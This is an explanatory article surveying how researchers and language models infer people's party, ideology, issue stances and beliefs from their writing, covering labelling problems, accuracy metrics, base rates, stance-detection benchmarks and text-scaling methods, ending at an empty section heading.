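# How language models infer political ideology, partisanship and specific beliefs from a person's writing

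## What is being inferred and how a guess is scored

Political inference from text means estimating a person's politics from their writing, such as posts, comments, essays or messages to a chatbot. Well before chatbots, researchers did this with classifiers, which are programs that sort items into fixed classes. These classifiers had to learn each task from examples with known answers. A large language model, which is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue or answer text, can do the task without those examples. A user can paste in a comment and ask which party its author probably supports. Researchers call this zero-shot use because the model works from instructions alone.

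An assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a large language model that a company has trained further to hold conversations and follow requests. It can often carry information from one conversation to the next. ChatGPT has custom instructions, where users can write notes about themselves, and memory, which stores or summarises past chats. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) used both features to give ChatGPT the political opinions of made-up users. An assistant can therefore gather far more information about one person than a single post contains, though much of it may have nothing to do with politics.

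### Party, ideology, stance and belief

Carol, an invented voter, is 61 and lives in Ohio. She calls herself a Republican and has voted Republican in every election since 1988. This is her partisanship, which means identifying with a party or steadily supporting it. Asked to place herself on a scale from 0 (very liberal) to 10 (very conservative), she picks 6. This is her ideology, a general political position that researchers usually express as a point on a left–right scale. The number they estimate for her is called her ideal point.

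Carol rejects her party's line on two issues. She wants a path to legal status for immigrants living in the country illegally, and she wants abortion to stay legal in most cases. Each of these is a stance, meaning a position for, against or neutral towards a named target (a person, a policy or a claim). She is also convinced that burglaries in her town have doubled in five years, though she has never written about it. That is a belief, meaning a specific claim she holds to be true.

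A program that read her posts on immigration and answered "Democrat" would be right about her stance but wrong about her party. A program that correctly identified her party and inferred her views from it would get both issues wrong. Neither program would infer anything about the burglaries.

Voters like Carol are not rare. In *Beyond Red vs. Blue*, Kiley, Oliphant and colleagues (2026) sorted 10,357 American adults into nine groups by their answers to 30 questions about values, without using their party affiliation. Roughly 15% of Republicans and people who lean Republican were in groups left of centre, and a similar share of Democrats were in groups right of centre. In the group Carol most resembles, 56% are or lean Republican and 37% are or lean Democratic.

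People in the same party also differ in ideology, even by their own ratings. Pew Research Center's *How Republicans and Democrats see their own ideology* reports an April 2026 survey in which Republicans rated themselves 7.1 on average on the 0-to-10 scale and Democrats 3.6, but only about a quarter of each side gave themselves the same rating as their party. Gallup's *New High of 45% in U.S. Identify as Political Independents* (2026) reports that about a third of Democrats and a fifth of Republicans call themselves moderate. A correct guess about someone's party therefore leaves much uncertainty about their ideology, and even more about their views on single issues, because those views are only loosely related to one another.

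### Where the "true" answer comes from

To score a guess, a researcher needs an answer to treat as true. This is the label, and it can itself be wrong.

The obvious way to label a writer's politics is to ask the writer. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used 3,511 members of Debate.org who had identified themselves as Republicans or Democrats. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2017) took its labels from a survey with a seven-point ideology scale, which includes moderates, whom a two-party label leaves out.

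Self-reported party is fairly reliable, but self-reported ideology is less so, because people may call themselves "conservative" out of attachment to a group (symbolic ideology) rather than because of their policy views (operational ideology). Yeung and Quek (2024), in *Self-reported political ideology*, gave Americans four statements and asked whether each defined a liberal, a conservative or neither. Only 36% got three or more right. They also asked some respondents to place themselves between two descriptions of the role of government that omitted the words "liberal" and "conservative". Democrats moved to the right and Republicans to the left, shrinking the gap between them from 2.12 points to 1.04 on a seven-point scale. A model that predicts the usual self-report well may partly be predicting which word a person likes. However, a 2026 working paper by Eisenberg and co-authors for Northwestern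 University's Institute for Policy Research found strong consistency between how people label themselves and the policy statements they agree with.

Only legislators cast their votes in public, and even those votes can give a misleading picture of ideology. Lewis (2026), in *Why are Ocasio-Cortez, Omar, Pressley, and Tlaib estimated to be moderates*, explains how NOMINATE, a widely used method for turning roll-call votes into ideal points, misplaced four of the most left-wing members of the House. In 2019 they were the only Democrats to join nearly all Republicans in opposing an emergency spending bill. NOMINATE treats a "no" from the left the same as a "no" from the right, so it moved all four towards the Republicans. Lewis and Anthony Fowler later built a model that allows for such protest votes, which make up only 1% to 3% of the total. In that model, six progressives whom older models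 had ranked between 56th and 187th most liberal in the House moved into the top seven, according to the University of Chicago's *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds*.

Researchers can also label politicians' writing by party instead of using their votes. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) did this with 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The labels are almost never wrong, but politicians write to sound like their party, and most people don't. In *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, Cohen and Ruths (2013) found that methods with reported accuracy above 90% on politicians and self-declared partisans were only about 65% accurate on users who mentioned politics without announcing a side. A classifier trained only on politicians correctly labeled 91% of other politicians but 11% of these users. Language models interpret text much better than the classifiers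 of 2013, but testing them on politicians can still overstate their accuracy on most people.

Membership of a partisan forum is a third, plentiful kind of evidence. Lee and colleagues labelled Reddit users by the partisan forum where fellow members consistently upvoted them. Five people who read samples of these users' comments agreed with the forum label 85% of the time on average, and their majority vote agreed 92% of the time. That check covers only users who join such forums and are upvoted there. *Classification without (Proper) Representation* (Alkiek, Zhang and Jurgens, 2022) compared forum participants with two other groups of Reddit users: those who had stated their politics in a comment and those who displayed a political tag beside their name. Fewer than half of the users in each of these two groups also took part in partisan forums. The groups also behaved differently, and classifiers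 trained on one group mostly did worse on the others.

Finally, researchers can have people read the texts and judge the author's views. These annotators see only what the author chose to post. *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys* (Joseph, Shugars and colleagues, 2021) compared annotations of tweets by 1,129 people with the same people's survey answers. The annotators almost never recognised people whose survey answers were neutral. Excluding neutral answers, around 30% of the people they judged pro-vaccine or pro-mask had given the opposite answer in the survey, as had about 25% of those they judged anti-Trump. Some had changed their minds between survey and tweet, but this does not explain all the disagreement, because two surveys of the same person agreed more often than a survey and a tweet did, however long the gap. Annotators had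 particular trouble with views on lockdowns, since a parent worn out by homeschooling, for example, might still support the policy.

A high score means that a model's guesses agree with the particular kind of label used to score them. If those labels come from annotators who read the text, a model that matches them perfectly will also repeat their mistakes about the author.

### What the scores mean

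Accuracy is the share of guesses that match the label. Random guessing gets about 50% with two equally common classes and 33% with three. When the classes are unequal, a program can score higher than this by always guessing the most common one. Gallup found that 45% of American adults called themselves independents in 2025, against 27% each for the two parties. A program that always answered "independent" would be right 45% of the time without using anything in the person's writing.

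Macro-F1 guards against this. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, sets out the parts. For each class, precision is the share of guesses for that class that are correct, and recall is the share of its true members that the classifier finds. F1 combines the two and is low if either is low:

F1 = 2 × correct guesses for the class ÷ (all guesses for the class + all true members of the class)

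Macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so a small class counts as much as a large one. Random guessing scores about 0.5 with two equal classes and 0.33 with three. The program that always answers "independent" scores about 0.21 because its F1 is zero for both parties. Opitz also warns that two different formulas are called macro-F1, and that their scores can differ by as much as 0.5 on the same results.

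Many classifiers give a text a score, such as how Republican it looks, before a cutoff turns that score into a class. AUC measures how well the scores separate two groups, regardless of the cutoff. It is the probability that a randomly chosen member of one group scores higher than a randomly chosen member of the other. *The Neutral Mask* reports an AUC of 0.935 for a simple classifier that uses a language model's internal activations. Given one tweet by a Republican member of Congress and one by a Democrat, the classifier scores the Republican's as more Republican about 94 times in 100. Alkiek and colleagues reached only 0.60 at best across all their kinds of Reddit user. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, whatever the sizes of the two groups. With three classes, researchers compute AUC for two groups at a time, which keeps chance at 0.5.

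The usual measure for a position on a scale is correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no linear relation. In Yeung and Quek's survey, the correlation between party and self-reported ideology was 0.58 with the standard question and 0.26 when the question omitted the words "liberal" and "conservative". Squaring these figures shows that party and ideology shared about a third of their variation in the first case and 7% in the second. Correlation ignores constant errors, so a model that placed everybody two points too far to the left could still score a perfect 1.

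A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that guesses made at 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Lee and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, macro-F1 was near 0.5 on the texts with the lowest rating and above 0.8 on those with the highest, so the ratings separated good guesses from those near chance. But the ratings are not probabilities, and someone who wanted to act on a guess about one person would need to know how often guesses with that rating are right.

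### Why rare beliefs are harder than parties

None of these measures determines what share of the people the classifier flags really belong to the group, which is what someone acting on a guess most needs to know. That share depends on how common the group is.

Suppose 5% of an assistant's users hold some belief, and a classifier flags 80% of the people who hold it and 20% of those who don't. Among 1,000 users, it flags 40 of the 50 who hold the belief and 190 of the 950 who don't. Only 40 of the 230 flagged users, or about 17%, hold the belief. If the classifier had the same error rates when identifying supporters of one of two equally common parties, 80% of the users it flagged would be supporters.

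| Among 1,000 users | A belief that 5% hold | A party that 50% support |
|---|---|---|
| True members of the group | 50 | 500 |
| Rightly flagged | 40 | 400 |
| Wrongly flagged | 190 | 100 |
| Share of flagged users who belong | 17% | 80% |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.58 | 0.80 |

Accuracy is identical in the two columns. In the first, a program that flagged nobody would beat the classifier, with 95%.

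The flag is still useful, since it more than triples the probability that a person holds the belief, from a base rate of 5%. That may be enough for an advertiser who messages thousands of people and can accept that most of them don't hold the belief. An assistant that treated every flagged user as a believer would be wrong about five times in six. For even half of the flags to be right while still catching 80% of holders, the classifier would have to leave about 96% of non-holders unflagged.

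Real parties are close to the easy case only if leaners are counted. Gallup put Democrats and Democratic leaners at 47% of adults in 2025 and Republicans and Republican leaners at 42%. Among those two groups, a classifier with the same 80% rates would be right in about 82% of its Democratic guesses and 78% of its Republican ones. Only 27% of all adults call themselves Republicans outright, and if the classifier had to pick them out from all adults, about 60% of the people it picked would be Republicans. The 10% of adults who lean to neither party will be misdescribed by any classifier that must choose between the two.

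To tailor an argument to a user's politics, an assistant would have to make a series of such guesses. It would have to infer the stance of a single text, then the author's place on a left–right scale and the author's party, perhaps from writing about unrelated topics. The model would have to represent this information internally in a form that can affect its answers, and the assistant would have to infer it from ordinary chats, where few people state their politics. It would then have to predict beliefs the user has never stated, where low base rates are the biggest problem, and choose an argument to suit those beliefs. Even if every guess were right, that argument might persuade no better than a good argument written for everyone.

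## Reading a stance on an issue from a text

The smallest of these guesses concerns one text and one issue. Researchers call the task stance detection. A program receives a text *u* and a target *t* and returns a label ŷ:

ŷ = f(t, u), where ŷ is favour, against or neutral

*Can Decision Models Understand Stance?* (Li, Ning and colleagues, 2026) uses the neutral label for texts that take no position, only report information, are too ambiguous to classify or have nothing to do with the target. In a conversation, the program also receives the earlier messages and each speaker's name, but it labels only the latest message.

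The format dates from SemEval-2016, the first shared competition on stance in tweets. Its rules, which *Friends and Enemies of Clinton and Trump* (2017) reproduces, let a tweet count as favouring a target even if it does so indirectly, for instance by attacking the target's opponents. One part of the competition used 707 tweets about Donald Trump and gave the teams no training examples about him. It was an early test of judging stance on a target without training examples about that target, which language models now do routinely.

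### Why angry words can signal support

Sentiment analysis, an older task, classifies a text as positive or negative in tone. Stance also depends on the target. Beck, Yazdani and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualized Prompting For Stance Detection On Social Media*, quote a tweet complaining that the people who moan about wearing a mask to save a life also defend gun rights after a mass shooting. Almost every word is hostile, but the hostility is directed at people who refuse masks, so the tweet favours masks. If the target is the Second Amendment, the same tweet opposes it. In a milder example from *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), someone calls a policy "harsh but necessary", which is negative in tone but supportive in stance.

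To measure how stance differs from sentiment, Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko (2016), in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets*, had people label the SemEval tweets for both. A tweet's sentiment helped a classifier identify its stance, but was not enough on its own.

### A prompt, step by step

Suppose Carol, the invented Republican who wants a path to legal status for immigrants, posts this: "Twenty years he's roofed our houses and paid his taxes, and they tell him to join a line that doesn't exist. Shame on Congress." *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) contains a prompt that could label it. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert on policy stances, then supplies the text, the issue, a short description of the issue and examples of what support and opposition look like. (A strictly zero-shot prompt leaves out the examples.) The model then works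 through these instructions:

1. Decide whether the text discusses or clearly implies the issue. A merely related topic doesn't count. Carol never mentions legalisation, but a line that a long-settled worker cannot join clearly implies it.
2. Decide whether the text takes a position. "Shame on Congress" does.
3. Decide whether the overall thrust is for or against. Carol blames the people who withhold legal status, so she is for it.
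4. Answer "neutral" if the opposite reading is equally plausible or if the text balances conflicting positions.
5. Answer "support" or "oppose" only if the stance is explicit or strongly implied.
6. Return two fields and nothing else: whether the text discusses the issue, and the stance.

The extra field in the last step distinguishes a text that doesn't address the issue from one that discusses it without taking a side. Most stance datasets label both as neutral.

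### How accurate current models are

Li and colleagues tested recent models on two datasets. VAST, from *Zero-Shot Stance Detection* (2020), pairs English reader comments from a *New York Times* debate section with a wide range of topics. Its test set has 3,006 records. ZS-CSD, from *Zero-Shot Conversational Stance Detection* (2025), contains conversations from Chinese social media. Its 2,584 test records cover only targets absent from its training data. The scores below are macro-F1 multiplied by 100. On this scale, chance is about 33.

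| Model | VAST | ZS-CSD | ZS-CSD, noun-phrase targets | ZS-CSD, claim targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 78.1 | 73.6 | 78.0 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 74.5 | 72.4 | 76.2 | 70.1 |
| Jev | 77.9 | 58.4 | 63.5 | 55.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74.0 | 56.9 | 61.6 | 54.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 73.8 | 53.2 | 60.8 | 48.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 79.9 | 60.9 | not reported | not reported |

Qwen2.5-7B, a small 2024 model that Li and colleagues trained on VAST's own examples, has the top score on VAST, though they ran it only once. Jev, a specialised model that picks from a fixed list of options, matches GPT-5.6 on VAST. On the conversations, Qwen2.5-7B and Jev both fall far behind the two large general-purpose models. Labelling a self-contained comment no longer requires a frontier model, but working out who is agreeing with whom still seems to require one. Scores on the conversations have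 nevertheless risen quickly since the 2025 paper that introduced ZS-CSD, in which the best model scored 43.8.

The test conditions make the ranking of the large models uncertain. Li and colleagues disabled thinking, so the models answered without writing out any reasoning first. They also gave GPT-5.6 up to 100 records per request and Claude Sonnet 5 up to 25, while the other prompted models received one at a time. More reasoning might have raised the scores, but the evidence is mixed. When Beck and colleagues asked four mid-sized models to reason step by step, scores fell on three of their four tweet datasets. But models with built-in reasoning did better than others in a study of Reddit posts, described below.

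Cost is no obstacle. GPT-5.6 labelled all of VAST for $3.90, or about an eighth of a cent per comment.

For an assistant, the kind of mistake matters more than the total number of mistakes. GPT-5.6 rarely mistakes a supporter for an opponent, but it often misjudges whether a message takes a side at all. On ZS-CSD, it confused favour with against in only 35 of 2,584 records. In its other 620 errors, about 95% of the total, it either read a stance into a neutral message or missed one that was there.

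All five prompted models did worse, by 6 to 12 points, when the target was a claim rather than a noun phrase. For example, someone who writes that a carbon tax is worth having if the government refunds the money to households clearly favours the target "carbon tax". But that writer may accept the claim "a carbon tax hurts poor families more than rich ones" (and want refunds for that reason), reject it or have no view. Li and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that claims are probably harder because they can contain negations, comparisons and conditions, all of which a text must address to count as agreement. Because a belief is a claim, models may also be worse at inferring someone's beliefs than their general attitude to a topic.

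### What makes a text hard

Niu and Zhang (2026), in *SICI*, tried to measure a text's difficulty separately from whether models label it correctly. They rate each pair of text and target from 0 (easy) to 4 (hard) on seven questions:

- Does the text name the target?
- Is the text mainly about the target?
- Is the stance indirect, as in sarcasm or metaphor?
- Does the reader need background knowledge?
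- Does the reader need the earlier conversation?
- Could people reasonably disagree about the label?
- Does the emotional tone point away from the stance?

The index combines the average rating with the highest one:

SICI = 0.65 × (average ÷ 4) + 0.35 × (highest ÷ 4)

The score includes the second term because one severe difficulty alone can hide a stance. A text with six ratings of 1 and one of 4 scores 0.58, whereas the average alone would give 0.36. GPT-4o-mini assigned the ratings. Two other models gave similar ratings on a sample of 200, but no people checked the ratings.

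Niu and Zhang then looked at 1,960 texts from SemEval-2016 and VAST that did take a stance. Accuracy was 76% for texts scoring below 0.45, 61% for those between 0.45 and 0.70, and 32% for those above 0.70. Text length barely predicted accuracy. Whether the text named its target made the most difference. On the SemEval tweets, accuracy was 91% when the tweet named the target directly and 61% when it didn't refer to the target at all.

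The type of error changed too. The models labeled too many of the easier tweets as opposing their target. On the hardest tweets they overused the neutral label, giving it to 68 of the 87 that opposed their target. Telling a model to choose a side more often would not solve this, because 87% of the hardest texts in VAST really were neutral. The model has to distinguish off-topic texts that imply a stance from those that contain none.

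More elaborate prompting did not help either. On 187 of the hardest SemEval tweets, a plain zero-shot prompt got 58.3% right. Accuracy was 57.8% with Wikipedia articles added, and 47.1% with either worked examples or a debate between several copies of the model. Niu and Zhang attribute this to missing information, such as what the author was replying to, that is in neither the text nor an encyclopedia.

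The models tested range from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, so the accuracy figures are out of date. GPT-4o already did much better than GPT-4o-mini on texts of middling difficulty, with 70% against 42% in the worst band. Newer models still do poorly on neutral texts, however. On ZS-CSD, GPT-5.6 scored 58.7 for the neutral label, below the much cheaper DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 64.9, though GPT-5.6 was far ahead on the other two labels.

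*StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results from a competition in which 30 teams, many using current language models, labelled the stance of Arabic tweets. The winning systems scored 89.9 on tweets about women driving and 94.0 on tweets about electric cars and a school-calendar reform, but the ranking averaged only the favour and against scores. With neutral included, the same two systems scored 66.5 and 87.9, which implies scores of about 20 and 76 for neutral alone. The score of 20 is based on only 34 neutral tweets. Still, the ranking gave teams a reason to guess a stance when in doubt, and their systems often assigned one to news headlines and factual reports.

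Irony was another common source of error in the competition. Users expressed opposition through lavish praise, prayers of thanks and mock congratulations, which models trained to recognise sentiment treated as sincere. Albalawi and colleagues found that the largest language models handled irony best, provided the prompt instructed them to look for it. Many tweets also did not name their target. For example, people attacked electric cars by complaining about the power grid.

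Replies are hard to classify for a related reason. "You can't be serious" supports a policy if it answers an opponent of that policy and opposes it if it answers a supporter. On ZS-CSD, Jev mistook favour for against, or the reverse, 373 times, while GPT-5.6 did so 35 times. Li and colleagues suspect that Jev fails to track who is answering whom. GPT-5.6, the strongest model, also did worse on long exchanges, scoring 79.7 on two-message conversations and 68.2 on those with six or more.

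### When the model goes by the writer

When a text is ambiguous, a model may rely on assumptions about what people think. *Zero-shot Tweet-Level Stance Detection Enhanced by External Knowledge and Reflective Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) includes a case study of a model that assumed support for environmental protection because most people approve of it. Assuming the majority view is reasonable for a random author but fails for people with unusual views, whose stances are the most informative to identify correctly.

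A worse possibility is that the model judges a stance by the kind of person who seems to be writing. Dubreuil, Gourru and colleagues (2025), in *Are Stereotypes Leading LLMs' Zero-Shot Stance Detection?*, tested five models for this, including GPT-3.5 and small versions of Llama and Mistral. They used software to sort existing posts by how complex the writing was and by whether it resembled African American English or Standard American English. They then balanced the groups so that each had the same share of supporters and opponents. Their main measure, equal opportunity, compares how often the model recognises a stance in each group:

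EO = (share of the group's true opponents labelled "against") − (the same share among everyone else)

They computed it for supporters in the same way. Zero means equal treatment.

The complexity of a post affected how the models labelled its stance. Among posts that opposed marijuana, Mistral recognised the opposition about 40 percentage points less often in the simplest posts than in the rest. Most of the models also tended to label complex posts as favouring Barack Obama. Across topics and groups, the gap averaged 8 points for GPT-3.5 and 20 for Falcon, the worst of the five models. Dialect had less effect. The paper's abstract reports significant stereotypes, including a link between African American English and opposition to Trump, but the results section reports "very little bias" from dialect, and the Trump link appeared in only one model, FLAN.

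Because the posts were real, the simple ones may also have stated their opposition less clearly, which could explain the complexity result. Matching the share of opponents does not rule this out. Testing the models on the same argument in simple and complex language would settle the question. All five models are at least two years old, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

An assistant with memory would have the person's earlier messages, which ought to help it interpret an ambiguous one. Beck and colleagues tested something close to this by adding to the prompt up to ten of the author's other tweets, chosen for their similarity to the one being labelled. Averaged over four models, the score rose by 4.5 points on American tweets about COVID-19, stayed flat on the SemEval tweets and fell by 3.2 points on tweets about company mergers. On the COVID-19 tweets, the additions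 corrected 14% of one model's labels but made 11% wrong. More than 90% of these new errors were labels of "favour" or "against", which suggests that the models read the author's general views into tweets that expressed none. Adding a short description of the target was safer, and raised the average score on the SemEval tweets by 5.1 points.

If an assistant interprets each new message using what it has already inferred about a user, it will start to misread neutral messages as confirmation.

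### When nobody supplies the target

In all these tests, the researchers told the model which issue to look for, but a user's messages don't come with a list of issues. In target–stance extraction, the model isn't given the issue, so it has to identify what a text is about as well as the stance it takes.

*Large Language Models Unpack Complex Political Opinions through Target-Stance Extraction* (Togay, Kunneman and colleagues, 2026) tested target-stance extraction on r/NeutralPolitics, a strictly moderated Reddit forum where posts average 106 words, compared with 17 for the SemEval tweets. Pairs of trained annotators labelled 1,084 posts, choosing from 138 targets that ranged from Joe Biden to trust in the Supreme Court. They agreed on the target in 568 posts and on both target and stance in only 385. An expert picked 200 of those 385 for the test: 50 with no target and 50 for each stance.

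OpenAI's o3, a 2025 reasoning model, scored highest, with 76 for targets and 87 for stances, using a prompt that included an example of each stance and a description of each target. GPT-4.1 scored 73 and 81 with instructions alone. Small models could often identify a stance but not its target. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, scored 67 for stances and 36 for targets.

The task requires both a target and a stance, so errors add up. Togay and colleagues' breakdown implies that o3 got both right in about 100 of the 150 posts that had a target. It also found a target in 20 of the 50 posts where the annotators saw none. The annotators had agreed on these posts, so they were probably easier than most. On 20 posts where the annotators had disagreed, o3 matched the expert in 12, gave a defensible answer in three and was wrong in five.

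Some of the mismatches are hardly mistakes. One person was happy to fund social programmes, especially compared with the money Republicans spend on war. The annotators labelled the post as support for social spending and o3 labelled it as opposition to the Republican Party, but it expresses both. Other mismatches show the tendency to infer a stance from little evidence. When someone asked why the Democratic Party doesn't treat campaign finance reform as a major issue, o3 interpreted this as criticism of the party, while the annotators treated it as a question. o3 was also much better at identifying politicians as targets than abstract targets such as trust in institutions, although the samples were small.

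A model can also work without the list of 138 targets. *Can Large Language Models Address Open-Target Stance Detection?* (2024) uses one prompt to have the model name the target in at most five words and a second to get the stance. This would catch issues nobody thought to list, but it makes answers hard to compare. An earlier draft of the Reddit study, *Target Stance Extraction with LLMs in Complex Political Discussions*, notes that a model could lose marks for writing "Trust in the US Military" where the annotators had "Stance toward the US Military". To add up a user's stances over many chats, an assistant would need to recognise the two as the same issue.

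### A text's stance and its author's belief

The same draft adopts the researcher Michael Burnham's definition, under which a text has a stance if a reader who knows the context would infer one. This makes stance a property of the text. The SemEval rules go further and count a tweet as favourable if its author is "echoing the stance of somebody else". A model can follow these definitions and still be wrong about what the author believes. Joseph and colleagues compared annotators' labels with survey answers and found that the annotators often made this mistake.

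People give an assistant political text that doesn't express their own opinion for many reasons. A user might paste in a newspaper column to get a summary, write a speech for a character in a novel, or defend the side a teacher assigned. A committed supporter of the minimum wage might ask for the best case against it to prepare for an argument. In each case, a correct stance label is weak evidence of what the user believes. The prompt that Li and colleagues used covers only the stance the text expresses, so it would not reveal this problem.

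Self-censorship causes the opposite problem. If Carol never mentions abortion because most of her friends are Republicans, there is no text to label. If she writes something vague to keep the peace, the correct label is neutral, even though she has a firm view. The neutral label therefore covers both people who have no opinion and people who don't state the one they have.

How strongly a text indicates its author's view depends on how much more likely people who hold that view are to write it than people who don't. Suppose 20% of users want to abolish the minimum wage, and they are 50 times as likely as other users to post an angry demand for abolition. Someone who posts one then has a 93% chance of holding the view. If they are only twice as likely as other users to ask an assistant for a speech in favour of abolition, someone who asks for one has a 33% chance of holding the view. A stance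 detector would give the post and the speech the same label.

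## Placing an author on a left–right scale

After labelling someone's stances on several issues, a researcher combines them into an ideal point. Nobody can observe a true ideal point, so researchers need something else to check a new method against. For American legislators, they usually use NOMINATE, which the political scientists Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal began developing in the early 1980s.

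### Scores from votes

NOMINATE treats every vote as a choice between two points on a map, one for where policy would stand if the bill passed and one for where it would stand if the bill failed. Each legislator also has a point on the map and will probably vote for the closer outcome. The program estimates all these points from the recorded votes by searching for the arrangement that makes those votes most probable, so legislators who often vote together end up close together. With a single left–right dimension, the current version, DW-NOMINATE, correctly predicts about 83% of votes in Congress. Adding a second dimension raises this to only about 85%.

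The program's scores measure who votes with whom, not the content of the bills, which is why protest votes moved four left-wing House members towards the Republicans. The program also needs people who vote on the same bills, so it can't place Carol, the invented Republican voter, who has written a lot of posts but has never cast a roll-call vote.

### Counting words

Before language models, researchers placed authors by counting their words. In Wordscores, which Laver, Benoit and Garry published in 2003, the researcher starts with reference texts whose positions are known, such as a left-wing manifesto at −1 and a right-wing one at +1. A word that is four times as frequent in the right-wing text scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. A new text's position is the average score of its words.

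Wordfish, which Slapin and Proksch published in 2008, needs no reference texts. It assumes that word counts follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with an average that depends on the author's position:

log(expected count of word j in text i) = aᵢ + bⱼ + wⱼθᵢ

- aᵢ allows for the length of text i, since a long text has more of every word.
- bⱼ is how common word j is in general.
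- wⱼ is how much the use of word j changes with position. If it is 0.5 for "taxpayer", an author one unit further right uses that word about 1.65 times as often.
- θᵢ is the position of the author of text i.

The program estimates all four from the counts alone. θ is whatever single dimension best accounts for the differences in wording, which need not be ideology. If one senator writes mostly about farming and another about the navy, θ will separate them by topic. Meanwhile, two people on opposite sides of a gun ban may use nearly the same words.

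Burnham (2023) notes in *Semantic Scaling* that a word-count model may treat the dialect word "y'all" as a sign of opposing Joe Biden. The word has no political meaning, but it is common in the American South, where opinions of Biden are lower. Burnham also cites earlier studies in which Wordfish did badly on social media and on legislators' press releases, and Wordscores disagreed with experts about European parties. These methods work best when all the authors write about the same topics, as party manifestos more or less do.

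Wording reveals party, at least among politicians. In *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019) estimated how well a listener who knew each party's habits of speech could guess the party of a member of Congress. From 1873 until about 1990, hearing one minute of speech raised the chance of a correct guess from 50% to somewhat under 60%. By the late 2000s, that chance was above 70%. Most of the increase came from the parties using different phrases for the same topics. The study corrected for the huge number of rare phrases, many of which only one party happened to use. A simpler measure would have counted these chance differences as partisanship.

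### Asking for a score and averaging

A language model can go by what a text means. Le Mens and Gallego (2023), in *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, used the simplest possible procedure:

1. Give the model one tweet, or one sentence of a longer document.
2. Ask where it stands from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), or for "NA" if it has no political content.
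3. Do the same with the author's other texts. For US senators, they used 100 tweets each.
4. Average the numbers and ignore the NAs.

If sᵢₖ is the score of the k-th political text by author i, and there are nᵢ such texts, the author's position is:

θᵢ = (sᵢ₁ + sᵢ₂ + … ) ÷ nᵢ

Averaging over many tweets cancels random errors, so a model that often misjudges single tweets can still place their author well. Averaging doesn't cancel an error that always goes in the same direction.

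O'Hagan and Schein (2023), in *Measurement in the Age of LLMs*, gave GPT-3.5 a list of senators' names and asked it to score each one, with negative numbers for left and positive for right. They didn't specify a range, so the model's first few scores set the range for the rest. To keep the order of the list from affecting the results, they shuffled the names many times, put each run's scores on a common scale and averaged them.

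### Asking who is more conservative

Comparing two people is often easier than giving either of them a number. Wu, Nagler and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Used to Estimate the Latent Positions*, found that ChatGPT often gave incomplete or inconsistent lists when they asked it to rank the whole Senate. They instead asked which of two senators was more conservative, for all 5,151 possible pairs, and turned the answers into a scale with the Bradley–Terry model:

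P(i is judged more conservative than j) = exp(θᵢ) ÷ (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

Equivalently, the log of the odds equals θᵢ − θⱼ, so the predicted result depends only on the gap between two people's positions. Suppose a model judges Ben more conservative than Carol in 80% of comparisons. The odds are 4 to 1, so the gap between Ben and Carol is log 4, or about 1.39. If the model judges Carol more conservative than Ana equally often, the gap between Ben and Ana is 2.77, which predicts that the model will judge Ben more conservative than Ana in 94% of comparisons. With many people, the program looks for the positions that best fit all the judgments.

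The same method works on texts. The model reads two and chooses the more conservative one. But models can favour a text because it comes first or second, and *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) describes corrections for this. *JEV versus LLMs* (Denney and DiGiuseppe, 2026) reports that the method also takes about 20 times as many requests as scoring each text once.

### Labelling stances first

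Burnham's method, Semantic Scaling, treats a person's posts like answers to a survey that nobody sent. The researcher chooses the issues, uses keywords to find posts about each one, and has a model label the stance of each post. The labelling works by testing statements such as "The author of this text supports Republicans" against the post. Burnham then counts each person's conservative and liberal posts on each issue and fits an item response model, a type of model that testing agencies use to estimate ability from exam answers:

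xᵢⱼ ~ Binomial(yᵢ, pᵢⱼ), with pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(δⱼ + αⱼθᵢ)))

Here xᵢⱼ is the number of conservative posts by person i on issue j, yᵢ is that person's total number of posts, and pᵢⱼ is the chance that any one of those posts is conservative and about issue j. The parameter δⱼ sets how common such posts are overall. The discrimination, αⱼ, is how sharply the issue separates left from right, and θᵢ is again the person's position. Dividing by the total matters because a moderate who posts constantly may write more conservative posts than a conservative who rarely posts. Burnham enters each issue twice, once for conservative posts and once for liberal ones, so that people who argue both sides don't look one-sided.

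The part in brackets, δⱼ + αⱼθᵢ, has almost the same form as the Wordfish formula. Here, though, j is a stance the researcher chose rather than any word that occurs in the texts.

In a small example, three people have each written ten posts on guns, ten on immigration and ten on taxes. To simplify the arithmetic, we replace yᵢ with the ten posts on the issue (a variant Burnham also mentions), set every δ to 0, and set α to 2 for guns and immigration and 1 for taxes. A real analysis would estimate these values from the data.

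| Conservative posts out of 10 | Guns | Immigration | Taxes | Ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 3 | −0.95 |
| Carol | 9 | 1 | 7 | 0.09 |
| Ben | 9 | 9 | 7 | 0.95 |

The ideal points are the best-fitting values, assuming that positions in the population have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Ben's ideal point of 0.95 predicts 8.7 conservative posts each on guns and immigration and 7.2 on taxes, close to the real counts. Carol's ideal point of 0.09 predicts about 5.4 each on guns and immigration, but she wrote 9 and 1. Someone who wrote five conservative posts on every issue would have an ideal point of 0, almost the same as Carol's.

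### How well the methods place politicians and parties

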